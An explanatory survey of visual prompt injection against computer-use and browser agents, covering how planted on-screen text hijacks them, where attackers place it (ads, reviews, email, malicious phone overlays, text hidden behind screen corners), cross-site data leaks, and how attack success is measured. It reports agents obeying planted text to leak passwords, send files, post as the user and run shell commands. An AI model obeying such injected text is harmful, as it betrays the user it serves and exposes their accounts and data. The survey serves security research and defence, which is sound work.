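# Visual prompt injection: how text on a screen can hijack computer-use agents

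## How an agent that reads screenshots can take page text for an instruction

A computer-use agent is a program in which an AI model operates a computer. The model is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It receives screenshots and replies with commands to move the mouse, click and type, and in many set-ups it can also open files and run terminal commands. A browser agent works similarly but only inside a web browser. People give these agents errands such as finding a hotel, filling in a form or answering email.

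Visual prompt injection is an attack on such agents. The attacker places words where the agent will look, perhaps in a product review, an advertisement or a pop-up, and the model acts on them as if they came from the user. The attack belongs to a wider family. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection the attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read while it serves someone else, such as a web page or an email, and the user's own request stays innocent. Visual prompt injection is indirect prompt injection in which the instruction is text rendered on the screen. (Attackers can also steer a model by altering an image's pixels in ways that spell out nothing at all. That is a separate technique.)

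### One cycle of the agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the blue kettle on a shop's site if it costs less than £40. Two developer guides, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* for Claude models and OpenAI's *Computer use* for GPT models, describe nearly the same loop for a task like this, as does Google for Gemini.

1. The agent framework, meaning the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the user's request and tells it which actions it may ask for.
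2. The framework captures the screen and sends the picture. Often the model's first reply is simply a request for this screenshot.
3. The model works out what to do next and writes a reply. It might contain a sentence of explanation, here that the kettle is in stock at £35, and then an action: a left click 980 pixels across and 610 down, where the purchase button is.
4. A parser, the part of the framework that reads the reply, turns it into a mouse operation.
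5. The framework carries out the click.
6. The framework sends back a new screenshot, and the model writes its next reply. The loop ends when a reply contains no request for an action.

The model requests actions, and the framework, which OpenAI calls the "hands on the keyboard and mouse", carries them out. OpenAI and Anthropic both let the model request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a press of Enter. Because a single reply can complete a multi-step operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to approve important actions to put the check before each action.

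An attack has to get through the agent's parser as well as its model. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as a chain of model, parser and environment, and measures how much of an attacker's influence survives each link. The paper tests optimised image patches, with no readable text, on five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Across 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's target string 84.5% of the time, the parser recognised the intended action 47.0% of the time, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted 20.3% of the time. Written instructions have to pass through the same links, but these proportions may not carry over to them or to larger models.

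### The same step with a box on the screen

Now suppose the shop's page also contains a box, perhaps from an advertiser, with text asking the reader to click the link below it. The user's request and the agent's earlier actions are the same as before, so only the screenshot differs. The attack has worked if the model next clicks the link when it would otherwise have clicked the purchase button.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, which proposes a detector for such screens, illustrate the problem with almost exactly this case and then put it into notation. At step t the agent chooses an action

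aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)

Here p is the prompt, made up of the developer's system prompt and the user's instruction. The history hₜ holds the earlier screenshots and the actions that followed them, and xₜ is the current screenshot. The policy π is the model's way of turning those inputs into an action. The attacker replaces xₜ with an altered screenshot x′ₜ, and succeeds when

π(p, hₜ, x′ₜ) ∈ Aₘₐₗ

where Aₘₐₗ is the set of actions that deviate from what the user's instruction called for. With the kettle, p is the request to buy it, hₜ is the search that found it, x′ₜ is the product page with the box on it, and the click on the advertiser's link is a member of Aₘₐₗ.

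The statement covers a single step, but the attack can affect later steps too. The next history, hₜ₊₁, will contain the altered screenshot and the wrong click, so from then on the attacker influences two of the three inputs. If the link leads to a page that the attacker runs, the attacker also controls everything on that page.

Much of the difficulty is in deciding which actions belong in Aₘₐₗ. Web pages are full of commands, and an agent has to act on some of them to do its work. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of guardrails against visual prompt injection, tells its detector that ordinary interface copy such as "Add to cart" or "Book now" is not an injection by itself, and that text counts as one only if acting on it would pull the agent away from the user's task. For example, an agent that dismisses a cookie notice is helping, even though the user never mentioned cookies. Whether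 a click belongs in Aₘₐₗ depends on what the user wanted, so an agent can't determine it from the pixels alone.

### Which words reach which agent

Frameworks differ in what they send the model, and so they differ in which planted words can reach it.

A screenshot agent receives only the rendered pixels. It reads a button's label from the image and specifies where to click by coordinates. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, describes screenshots as the input closest to what humans perceive and tests them alongside several alternatives. *RiOSWorld* (2025), which measures risky behaviour in computer-use agents, uses only screenshots because preliminary trials suggested that models performed well enough without the other inputs. *OS-Omni* (2026) also uses screenshots alone for its main results. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive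 Visual Prompt Injection*, reserve "computer-use agent" for agents that rely on screenshots alone, while other writers use it for anything that controls a whole computer.

A Set-of-Mark agent gets a screenshot on which the framework has drawn numbered boxes around the clickable elements, usually with a text list of them. The model can click element 14 by its number instead of estimating its position, as the visual agents in *VisualWebArena* (2024) do. According to *ScienceBoard* (2025), the boxes come from the accessibility tree, the text description of an interface that operating systems and browsers provide for screen readers. In *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of web tasks, each entry in the tree gives an element's role (such as a link), text and properties. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* is similar to Set-of-Mark but draws no boxes. The model can read a tree in which every element has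 a reference number, take a screenshot, or do both.

A page-source agent works from the page's HTML or from the DOM, the browser's structured version of that HTML. It may receive no image.

A screenshot and an accessibility tree show only some of the same content. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) includes tasks that depend on the differences. Some use coloured table rows or a chart drawn on a canvas, which don't appear in the tree, while others have answers that are in the tree but not visible in the screenshot. According to Anthropic, trees also often miss embedded video and frames loaded from other sites. Whether planted text reaches an agent therefore depends on which views it uses.

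| Where the injected text is | Screenshot agent | Set-of-Mark agent | Page-source agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary comment, notice or pop-up, in view | Yes | Yes, in the picture and often in the list | Yes |
| Inside a photograph, or drawn on a canvas | Yes | Yes, in the picture only | No |
| In the page's code but never displayed | No | Only if the list includes it | Yes |
| Further down the page | After scrolling | After scrolling, or earlier if the list covers the whole page | Yes, unless the framework trims the page to what is in view |

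Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Mind the Web* that text planted in a comment works against every kind of agent, that words inside an image work only against agents that use screenshots, and that an agent that combines several views can be attacked through each of them. A Set-of-Mark agent may receive the attacker's words twice, in the screenshot and in the text list, because a pop-up built from ordinary page elements can get its own entry in that list.

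An agent can sometimes read text that the user cannot see. Anthropic's announcement about the resistance of Claude Opus 4.5 to prompt injection gives the example of an email with instructions hidden in white text. An agent that receives the email as text can read them easily, but one that works from screenshots would need at least a trace of contrast. Screenshots also don't show where a button leads. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the destination is in the HTML, so an agent working from pixels has to judge the button by its label and surroundings.

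### No reliable mark of who is speaking

A person looking at the kettle page knows that the box is not their own request, because they remember what they wanted. The model gets the request and the box in the same input. Language models process all their input as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of data. The sequence includes the developer's rules, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and the contents of web pages. Developers divide it with role tags. A "user" tag marks text the model may take orders from, while a "tool" tag marks outside material it should treat only as information.

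In Anthropic's interface, the framework returns each screenshot as a block labelled as a tool result, inside a message whose role is "user". The label applies to the whole image, including the price, the purchase button and the attacker's box. The agent has to use the price and the button while disregarding the box. Even a model that respected the label perfectly would still have to work out which parts of the image to use.

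Models do not follow the labels perfectly, either. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines why. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages that the model had written as private reasoning scored 85% on the probe for "own reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's words. The tags barely affected the score, which depended on how the text sounded.

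Role confusion affected how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most. In another test, the attack text imitated the model's own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues had the text reworded to keep its argument without the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

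Those experiments all used text. Applying their results to a picture of a dialog box is an inference, though a fairly natural one, since a box can look authoritative because of its design as well as its wording. When Ye and colleagues planted an ordinary fake user command in a web page, it worked 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. So models can often resist, which counts against *SnapGuard*'s claim that prompt injection results from the agent's "inability to distinguish" benign page content from malicious content. Ye and colleagues think models resist mostly by recognising attacks that resemble ones from training, with little ability to tell where the text came from. If that is right, resistance should be weakest against wording the model has not seen before.

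OpenAI's guide for developers includes the rule that only direct instructions from the user count as permission, however urgent instructions on the screen look. The rule is good, but developers add the suggested wording to the prompt as more text, and the model still has to apply it to every line of each screenshot.

### Reading as the weak point

Text in images could mislead AI models before computer-use agents existed. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and using text to classify images, and he suggested research into attacks that use written words. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, and The Decoder reported at the time that it classified a poodle as a piggy bank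 when several dollar signs were added to the picture. OpenAI's post on the work called these typographic attacks and said that they exploit "the model's ability to read text robustly".

In CLIP's case, the written word outweighed the object in the picture, but the model was not following an instruction. Hijacking requires a model that follows instructions, and by 2023 products that fetched outside content were using such models. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on attacks against web agents, credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with showing that an attacker can manipulate an application by putting instructions in such content, without any control over the user's prompt. This is called indirect prompt injection. Also in 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4V, a vision-language model that could follow instructions written as whole sentences in an image.

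In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a model's vulnerability to instructions placed in an image is related to its ability to read text. They took 500 images, each with a task for the model, and added a white margin at the top containing an instruction to drop that task and do another. An attack counted as successful only if the model did the attacker's task alone and did it correctly. Attacks succeeded in 15.8% of cases against GPT-4V, 6.6% against Gemini, and between 0.6% and 1.8% against three open models. The researchers also scored the same five models on questions that required reading text in images, and found a correlation of 0.861 between reading accuracy and attack success.

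A correlation across five models is weak evidence, and the two models that read text best were also better at following instructions in general. Reading ability also doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4V read the planted text accurately but complied more often when the same instruction was given as typed text. Still, a model can't follow an instruction it can't read, which partly explains the low scores of the models that read poorly.

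An agent cannot simply ignore text on the screen, because it has to read prices, error messages and button labels to do its job. Anthropic's tool includes a zoom action that lets the model inspect small print at full resolution, which also makes an attacker's small print legible. Kimura and colleagues tried adding a line to GPT-4V's system prompt telling it to ignore instructions in the image, which cut the attack's success rate from 15.8% to 1.8%. That rule is workable for a model that answers questions about photographs, but an agent that followed it literally would get stuck on a page that asked for a postcode.

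When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, its documentation warned that commands on web pages or in images might override the user's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the warning at the time. The current documentation, written for Claude Opus 5.5, repeats it in nearly the same words. It also describes the training and automatic screenshot scanning that Anthropic has since added, but tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data even with these protections.

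## Who can put text on the screen, and what a hijacked agent can do

An attacker can get a box onto the kettle page without breaking into the shop's servers. Websites often publish text written by other people, and browsers assemble many pages from parts that different companies supply. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third-party content on 92% of web pages, and 66 outside parties on the median site among the top thousand. Those parties load material from others in turn, so a site's owner may not know who supplied everything on the page.

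*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) defines content as untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it, whichever server it came from. The server is a poor guide because third-party scripts often write directly into the site's own page. When Iqbal crawled 1,270 pages, the browser attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. Most of those elements are presumably harmless, and few would let a stranger add text. Some places do allow it, and an attacker's chance of success in each depends on how much they have to control, what they know about the user's task, and whether the agent will go there.

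### Places open to outsiders

An attacker can put text on a page by buying an ad. In *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses the ad's title, text, button label and link, but can't run code on the page or put anything outside the ad slot, so the most the ad can do is get the agent to click through to the attacker's own page. The attacker also doesn't know which agent will see the ad or what its user wants, whereas some earlier pop-up studies assumed an attacker who knew the user's request and could put a box anywhere. To guess what users might want, Wang and colleagues gave a vision-language model the host site's homepage, had it list what visitors were likely to be doing, and worked those guesses into the ad. Shapira and colleagues point out that targeted advertising can narrow the audience, for instance to the customers of one bank.

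If an advertising network accepts the ad, paying for more views makes an agent more likely to see it. The *AdInject* experiments didn't test whether a network would accept such an ad, because the researchers served the ads themselves on test sites.

On a marketplace, a seller writes their own product page, which gives them control of far more of the screen than an advertiser has. They can also guess the agent's task, since an agent looking at a kettle is probably comparing kettles or buying one. The agent will find the page if it ranks well in a search. Nikolić and colleagues trust a shop's official listings but not those it gathers from third parties. They also exclude sites that the attacker owns outright, arguing that visiting one is unsafe anyway and that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations. That argument is weaker for an agent that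 has just clicked an attacker's ad, because the ad can lead to a site the attacker owns.

Attackers can easily post reviews and comments, since they need an account at most, but their text competes with other users' posts and a moderator may delete it. They can infer the agent's task only from the page. Whether the agent reads the comment depends partly on that task. Nikolić and colleagues contrast filtering a shop for pink shirts, which doesn't require reading reviews, with a task that does. But an agent that works from screenshots may scroll past reviews it doesn't need, which still puts them in its input.

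*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) classified the pages that three automated research systems retrieved, and found that 16.7–23.4% came from platforms where users write the content. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages for every system. One system retrieved an average of 28.4 pages per query, which works out to at least four user-written pages. These systems fetch pages as text. The count covers only eight large platforms, so it leaves out reviews on shopping sites.

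*MIRAGE* tests an attacker who controls only reviews, comments, messages and profile text. The researchers took 96 screenshots from ten mobile apps and made 1,111 altered versions in which one such item contained an instruction or lure. Five models chose the attacker's action in 23.0–30.2% of cases. The average was 43% in Amazon's app and 20% in TikTok's, and the paper links these differences to how much of the screen each app gives to users' content. The limits on the attacker's control are realistic, but the model that wrote each lure was told the user's goal, which a real attacker wouldn't usually know. The researchers also chose goals for which it was plausible to tap something in the user-written areas. Someone writing a malicious review for unknown visitors would probably succeed less often.

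With email, an attacker needs only the agent's address and doesn't have to wait for it to find a page. If the agent's job is to handle the inbox, it will open the message unless a spam filter catches it first. The attacker may also know the agent's job well. *MATRA* (2026), a threat analysis of a business deployment of the agent OpenClaw, rates a malicious customer who writes to the support inbox as the most realistic adversary, because this person has direct access and a clear motive and needs little skill. It lists outsiders who plant text on web pages as a separate, opportunistic threat.

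Chat messages work similarly, but many services restrict who can message whom, so the attacker may first have to join a group or become a contact. To use a shared document, the attacker needs permission to edit it or a way to get the user to accept a document the attacker made. Edit permission is harder to get than an email address, but a colleague or contractor who has it may know exactly what the agent will use the document for. The agent sees the text only if its task leads it to that file. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists search results, the clipboard and messages from other agents as further inputs that an attacker may control.

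### Other apps drawing over the display

On a phone or computer, the attacker's text can also come from outside the page. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run on a PC and operate an Android phone through its debugging connection. The attacker must first get a malicious app onto the phone. The agent can then hardly avoid it, because the app can put text on top of whatever the agent is looking at.

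The paper divides seven attacks between two attack surfaces. The first, screen perception, covers three ways of changing what the agent sees:

- A transparent layer displays text too faint for people to notice, which the tested models could nearly always read. The app needs permission to draw over other apps.
- The app hides text behind the phone's rounded corners or camera cut-out. Screenshots are rectangular, so they include pixels that the glass never shows.
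- A copy of another app's login screen appears when that app opens, and the agent types the user's password into it. The app needs the accessibility permission, which also lets it detect which app has just opened.

A little geometry gives the space available in a corner. If the corner has radius R, then at a distance y below the top edge the hidden strip has width

w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On a Google Pixel 4, R is 132 pixels. Twelve pixels down, the strip is about 78 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues found that this was enough for a short command.

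The second surface, misused channels, consists of the connections between the phone and the agent's software. A malicious app can alter a screenshot file before the PC collects it, intercept text that the agent types (in two ways), or get a command to run on the PC. The three screen attacks worked on all five agent frameworks in the study, while three of the four channel attacks worked only on some. The app can collect much more information about the task than an advertiser can, since it detects which apps open and sometimes reads what the agent types. But someone has to install it first, and the researchers accept that people who use only carefully vetted app stores face less risk.

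### What the agent is able to do

A planted comment can do minor or severe harm, depending on what the agent can reach. Shapira and colleagues list nine types of harmful action and match them to three types of browser agent. The first runs as an extension in the user's own browser, with access to all its logged-in accounts. The second opens a fresh browser on the user's computer. The third runs in a browser on a remote server, and some agents of this type keep logins between sessions.

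| What the attacker gets the agent to do | What the agent must have | Extension | Fresh local browser | Remote browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the task, repeat an action endlessly, visit another site, or give the user false information | Nothing special | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post, send or buy as the user, or collect private data from accounts | A logged-in account or stored login details | Yes | If it logs in for the task | If it keeps logins |
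| Take over a login | Passwords that the browser fills in, or a session that allows a password reset | Yes | If it logs in for the task | If it keeps logins |
| Send local files to the attacker | Access to the file system | If the user allows it | Yes | No |
| Turn on the camera or microphone | Permission that the user gave a site earlier | Yes | No | No |

The actions in the first row need no privileges but can still cost the user money. A wrong click may take the agent to a page the attacker runs. False information can cause a loss without another click by the agent, since a user who believes a doctored flight comparison may buy the expensive ticket themselves.

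An agent can do more harm when it has access to a user's accounts. Shapira and colleagues planted comments on a travel site they had built and asked agents to do ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. An extension called Do Browser published a confession of theft from a test Twitter account. It also revealed a Facebook password that the browser had filled in and sent it to the researchers' server. Browser Use, which opens a fresh browser on the user's computer, sent them a system file. In 20 trials for each combination of model and harmful action, Browser Use did what the planted text asked 80–100% of the time. The researchers used models such as GPT-4o and sometimes reworded the text to make it work, so these results are better evidence of what an agent's access allows than of how often current agents fail.

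A hijacked agent can make purchases only if it can use an account with a saved card or the user has given it card details. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, some realistic deployments let the agent make payments, send messages, delete things, enter credentials or change permissions. The paper's threat model doesn't assume that separate software always checks these actions. As the attack tasks in *VPI-Bench* (2025) illustrate, an agent confined to a browser can delete the user's emails or send out files from their online storage, but it needs wider access to delete files on the computer itself.

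A hijacked agent with access to a terminal can run commands. Agents that aren't meant to have this access may still have it by accident, as the phone study showed. Zhang and colleagues asked AppAgent, one of the five frameworks, to send a WeChat message.

1. The malicious app displayed a faint notice that got the agent to wait before taking its next screenshot.
2. The app used the delay to alter the screenshot file, adding an instruction to type a certain string into the chat.
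3. The model obeyed and asked to type the string.
4. The framework pasted the string into a command for the PC's shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The string contained a character that the shell treats as the end of one command and the start of another, so the PC ran the second part as a command of its own.

The demonstration command only saved the name of a folder, but a real attacker could have used the same route to install software. An app on the phone had run a command on the PC using two ordinary Android permissions, for drawing over the screen and writing to shared storage. Four of the five frameworks had the flaw, and the fifth did not have it because it encodes text before sending it. The flaw is an old programming mistake with a known fix, which is to pass the text to the shell as data.

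### How one agent crosses the walls between websites

Browsers try to keep websites apart. Under the same-origin policy, a page w has an origin made up of three parts of its address:

o(w) = (scheme, host, port)

The scheme is usually http or https, the host is the site's name, and the port is a number that identifies the connection. A script running on page wₖ may read data belonging to page wₛ only if o(wₖ) = o(wₛ). So a script on the kettle shop's page can't read the user's bank statement, even when the bank's site is open in another tab.

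The policy restricts scripts. It doesn't stop a person from copying a number from one site to another, and the browser treats an agent's clicks and typing as the user's own. The agent can open both sites as the logged-in user, and what it read at the bank stays in its history (hₜ in the earlier formula) when it moves to the second site. An attacker can then use text on that site to get the agent to reveal the bank information. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because the attacker gets it to use authority that the attacker lacks.

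*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with imitation websites. An agent first handled private information on one page, such as a bank's or an airline's. It then visited a second page, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where planted text asked for that information. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data into the second page. For ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the published results add up to 99 violations in 150 runs. The attacker owned the whole form on Google Forms, where there were 29 violations in 30 runs, but could only post on the other four sites, where there were 70 in 120. Ownership may not explain the whole gap, because people expect a form to ask for personal details.

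The researchers gave the attacker an advantage in these tests by writing each request to match the data that the agent had just handled. Still, the planted text clearly caused the agent to transfer the data. When the researchers removed the text and had an agent visit the same two pages in turn, no data moved from one page to the other.

Iqbal describes two more protections that weaken in the same way. Websites strip comments of anything a browser might run as code, but an instruction in plain English contains no code, so it passes through. Browsers require a click before a site can open a pop-up, and permission before it can use the camera, on the assumption that a person is deciding, but an agent operating the browser may make the click itself.

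Applying the same-origin rule to the agent itself can interrupt legitimate tasks and still permit leaks, as two test cases in *SPIDES* (2026) show. In one, the user's task requires the agent to carry a product name from one site to another. A guard that enforces the rule interrupted the user for approval in all 25 runs. In the other, a direct message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The rule permits this leak because the message, the address and the profile all belong to one site.

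Sometimes an attacker can succeed without moving any data, by getting the agent to approve an access request. In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), an agent summarising an update on one site finds a note saying that the work is blocked until someone clears an access request. The link leads to a consent page on a second site, where the user is logged in. If the agent approves the request, it authorises access that the user never mentioned.

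### Would a person notice?

One objection is that visible text is a weak attack, because an attacker can't hide text very well if it has to be readable. A user who saw a box telling the agent to click a strange link would stop the agent, and on a public page, moderators or other visitors might report the text.

The user may not be watching when an agent is hijacked. People delegate errands so they can do something else, and a remote agent's browser may never appear on the user's display. Shapira and colleagues assume that agents work without constant supervision, as does *AdInject*. One of Shapira's tests suggests that delegation can also weaken an agent's own checks. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, usually asked before submitting a comment. When the user said they were going for coffee and told it to handle the whole task, it posted an embarrassing comment without asking.

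A user who checks only the finished task may have little reason to suspect an attack. In one *AdInject* test, an agent using GPT-4o clicked the planted ad in 93.5% of tasks, but it completed 45.8% of its tasks, compared with 44.9% without the ad. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent could often recover after the click.

Watching helps, though less than the objection assumes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on sites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance and trick questions. Supervised agents avoided more of these than agents working alone, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and they still missed some. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on programming tasks. These people ran tests and inspected the output but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.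 They were about as confident on tasks where they missed more defects as on tasks where they missed fewer. Neither study used injected text, and a blunt command in a pop-up is probably easier to spot than a programming error.

However, attackers can make a lure look like an ordinary review without making it much less likely to work. When people rated the altered screenshots in *MIRAGE* for realism, the ratings had almost no correlation with whether the attack succeeded (−0.03). Supervision doesn't help against text at 3% opacity or behind the corner of a phone's screen, because the user can't see it even when looking straight at it.

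## How attack success is counted

Published attack success rates for computer-use agents range from near 0% to 100%, partly because the agents and attacks differ and partly because researchers count success differently. An attack success rate is the share of attacked units in which the attacker gets what they wanted, but researchers choose different units and different definitions of success.

A hypothetical test shows how much the measures can differ. A research team gives the kettle-buying agent 100 shopping tasks of ten steps each. The attacker's box is in view at every step, so the agent faces it 1,000 times. Clicking the box opens a form beside it, where the attacker wants the agent to enter the user's home address. The agent clicks the box on 50 steps, spread over 20 tasks, and submits the address in 8 tasks. The team then runs all the tasks twice more. Over the three runs, the agent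 submits the address at least once in 15 of the 100 tasks. It completes 80 of the user's tasks without the box and 70 with it.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step success | Steps with a click on the box ÷ steps with the box in view | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
| Per-task success, if a click is the goal | Tasks with at least one click ÷ attacked tasks | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Attempted rate | Tasks in which the agent starts on the attacker's task ÷ attacked tasks | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
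| Completed rate | Tasks in which the agent finishes the attacker's task ÷ attacked tasks | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
| Success within three attempts | Tasks in which at least one of three attempts works ÷ attacked tasks | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% |
| Loss of ordinary performance | Share of user's tasks completed without the attack − share completed with it | 80% − 70% = 10 points |

All six results describe the same agent and the same box, and a paper could honestly put any of them in its abstract.

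### From steps to tasks

A per-step rate can sound reassuringly low, but an errand has many steps. If the agent clicks with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one click in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent has a 5% chance of clicking at each step, it gets through ten steps safely with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. It would click at least once in about 40% of ten-step tasks.

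The hypothetical agent clicked in only 20% of tasks because its clicks were bunched together. Across 100 ten-step tasks, the same fifty clicks could have fallen in just five tasks, with a click at every step, or in fifty tasks, with one click each. A per-step rate of 5% over ten steps can therefore correspond to a per-task rate anywhere from 5% to 50%.

Real steps are not independent. Consecutive screenshots look alike, and the model's history shows how it responded to the attack last time, so it may well do the same again. Tasks also differ in how easy they are to attack. Suppose each task has ten steps, and the agent clicks 10% of the time in half the tasks and never in the other half. The average is 5% a step, but the agent clicks at least once in about 33% of tasks, compared with 40% if every step had an independent 5% chance. Dependence can also raise the figure for the same average,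 for example if an agent that has clicked once notices its mistake and never clicks again.

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) reports a test with a 15-step limit in which agents clicked on pop-ups in 5.9% of steps and 32% of tasks. If each step had an independent 5.9% chance of a click, 60% of 15-step tasks would include at least one. Some tasks may have ended early, which would explain part of the gap. This calculation can help check whether two reported rates are plausible together, but it can't predict one from the other.

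### What counts as another attempt

If each attempt independently works with probability q, then at least one of k attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Repeated attempts may not be independent, however, since an agent that reliably ignores a given text will ignore it on the tenth try too.

Researchers also combine repeated runs differently. *VPI-Bench* runs each case three times and averages the results. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, also runs each case three times but counts an attack as successful if any run succeeds. If every attack succeeded in exactly one of its three runs, the attack success rate would be 33% by the first method and 100% by the second.

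Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Their example is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to comply with a harmful request. As they raised the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, the average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, while the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Two models with the same single-try average can therefore differ in how often repeated tries succeed.

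"k attempts" can mean k runs of the same text or k texts that the attacker revised between attempts. Some developers publish figures of the second kind. Repeating the same text measures how much the agent's behavior varies from run to run. When the attacker revises the text, the result also depends on the attacker's skill.

### Starting, finishing and doing the user's work anyway

The attempted rate and the completed rate can differ widely. In one group of tests by Liao and colleagues, text planted on the forum tried to make the agent steal a file from the user's computer. An agent using GPT-4o attempted the theft in 88% of cases and completed it in none. The researchers point to the complexity of these thefts, which required the agent to extract a file's contents and send them out through the site. The completed rate is what matters to that agent's user, but the attempted rate is more informative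 about the risk with a more capable agent.

A completed rate can also leave out harm. Some attacks in *VPI-Bench* ask the agent to upload a file and then delete it. If the agent only uploads the file, the attack counts as a partial execution, not a success, even though the attacker now has the file. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 142 attacked tasks in Android apps, counts partial executions as successes, so its attack success rate is closer to an attempted rate.

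A drop in performance on the user's task measures disruption, but a hijacked agent can still complete that task. When Liao and colleagues ran 50 tasks from start to finish, OpenAI's Operator and an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the user's task every time an attack succeeded. The drop can also depend on the test's step limit. Their shorter tests allowed ten steps, so an agent that used several on the attacker's task could run out before it finished the user's.

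*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests a different type of attack, includes a measure suited to quiet hijacks:

tasks in which the attack succeeds and the user's task is complete ÷ tasks in which the user's task is complete

If the kettle agent gave away the address in 6 of the 70 tasks it completed, this rate would be about 9%.

### Counting at each link

The same attack on an agent can have a high or low success rate depending on where researchers measure success along the chain from model to computer. The AgentHijack rates given earlier (84.5%, 47.0% and 20.3%) were measured at three points in that chain. Liu and colleagues combined 15 attacker goals, such as copying a private key or stopping a service, with two web pages and four harmless user tasks. This gave 120 cases for each of five models, and each rate is a percentage of all 600 cases.

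- **Text output.** The model's reply contains the whole of the attacker's target string (507 cases).
- **Parser.** The parsed actions match the intended sequence, which is to open a terminal and enter the command in the form the framework expects (282 cases).
- **Real effect.** The computer's final state shows the result, for instance a copied file or a stopped service (122 cases).

If every case that passed one check had also passed the earlier ones, 56% of the attacks would have got past the parser, and 43% of those would have had an effect. The 56% is approximate because the paper sometimes describes the text-output figure as a result of offline tests.

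The overall figures also conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Text output | Accepted by the parser | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

Of the five models, UI-TARS is the most vulnerable when attack success is judged by text output, but the safest when it is judged by what happened to the computer. Liu and colleagues found that UI-TARS often clicked the wrong place or repeated the same action. Aguvis tended to produce malformed commands, EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting, and the Qwen models often drifted back to the user's task. The paper's list of typical failures does not include recognising the attack. Fixing the misplaced clicks might therefore raise UI-TARS's figure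 in the last column without making the model more likely to follow injected instructions.

The same counting method works for written instructions, although these attacks used image patches. A stricter parser would have lowered the figures in the last two columns, so a success rate measures the model and its framework together.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

The simplest way to count success is an exact match, in which a program checks whether the agent clicked inside the attacker's box or whether its reply contains a certain string. This check is easy to run and unambiguous, but it covers only goals that a single action can meet. It also counts accidental clicks as successful attacks. Researchers can estimate how many clicks are accidental by showing the agent an empty box.

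For longer attacks, a script can check the machine afterwards to see whether a file is missing or an email has reached the attacker's address, regardless of the steps the agent took. However, someone has to write a check for every goal, and a check for a completed theft gives the same result whether the agent gave up at the last step or never started.

A language-model judge reads the log of a run and decides what the agent was trying to do, so it can recognise attempts and partial executions. But the log may contain the attacker's words, which could mislead the judge as well as the agent. Liao and colleagues therefore use scripts to measure success and a language model only to measure attempts. *VPI-Bench* uses a majority vote of three models for both, and the votes matched human labels for 98% of attempts and 95% of completions in a sample of 100 logs. Chen and colleagues run a script first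 and send only the unclear cases to a language model, which agreed with people on 92.1% of 76 such cases. These cases were presumably harder than average.

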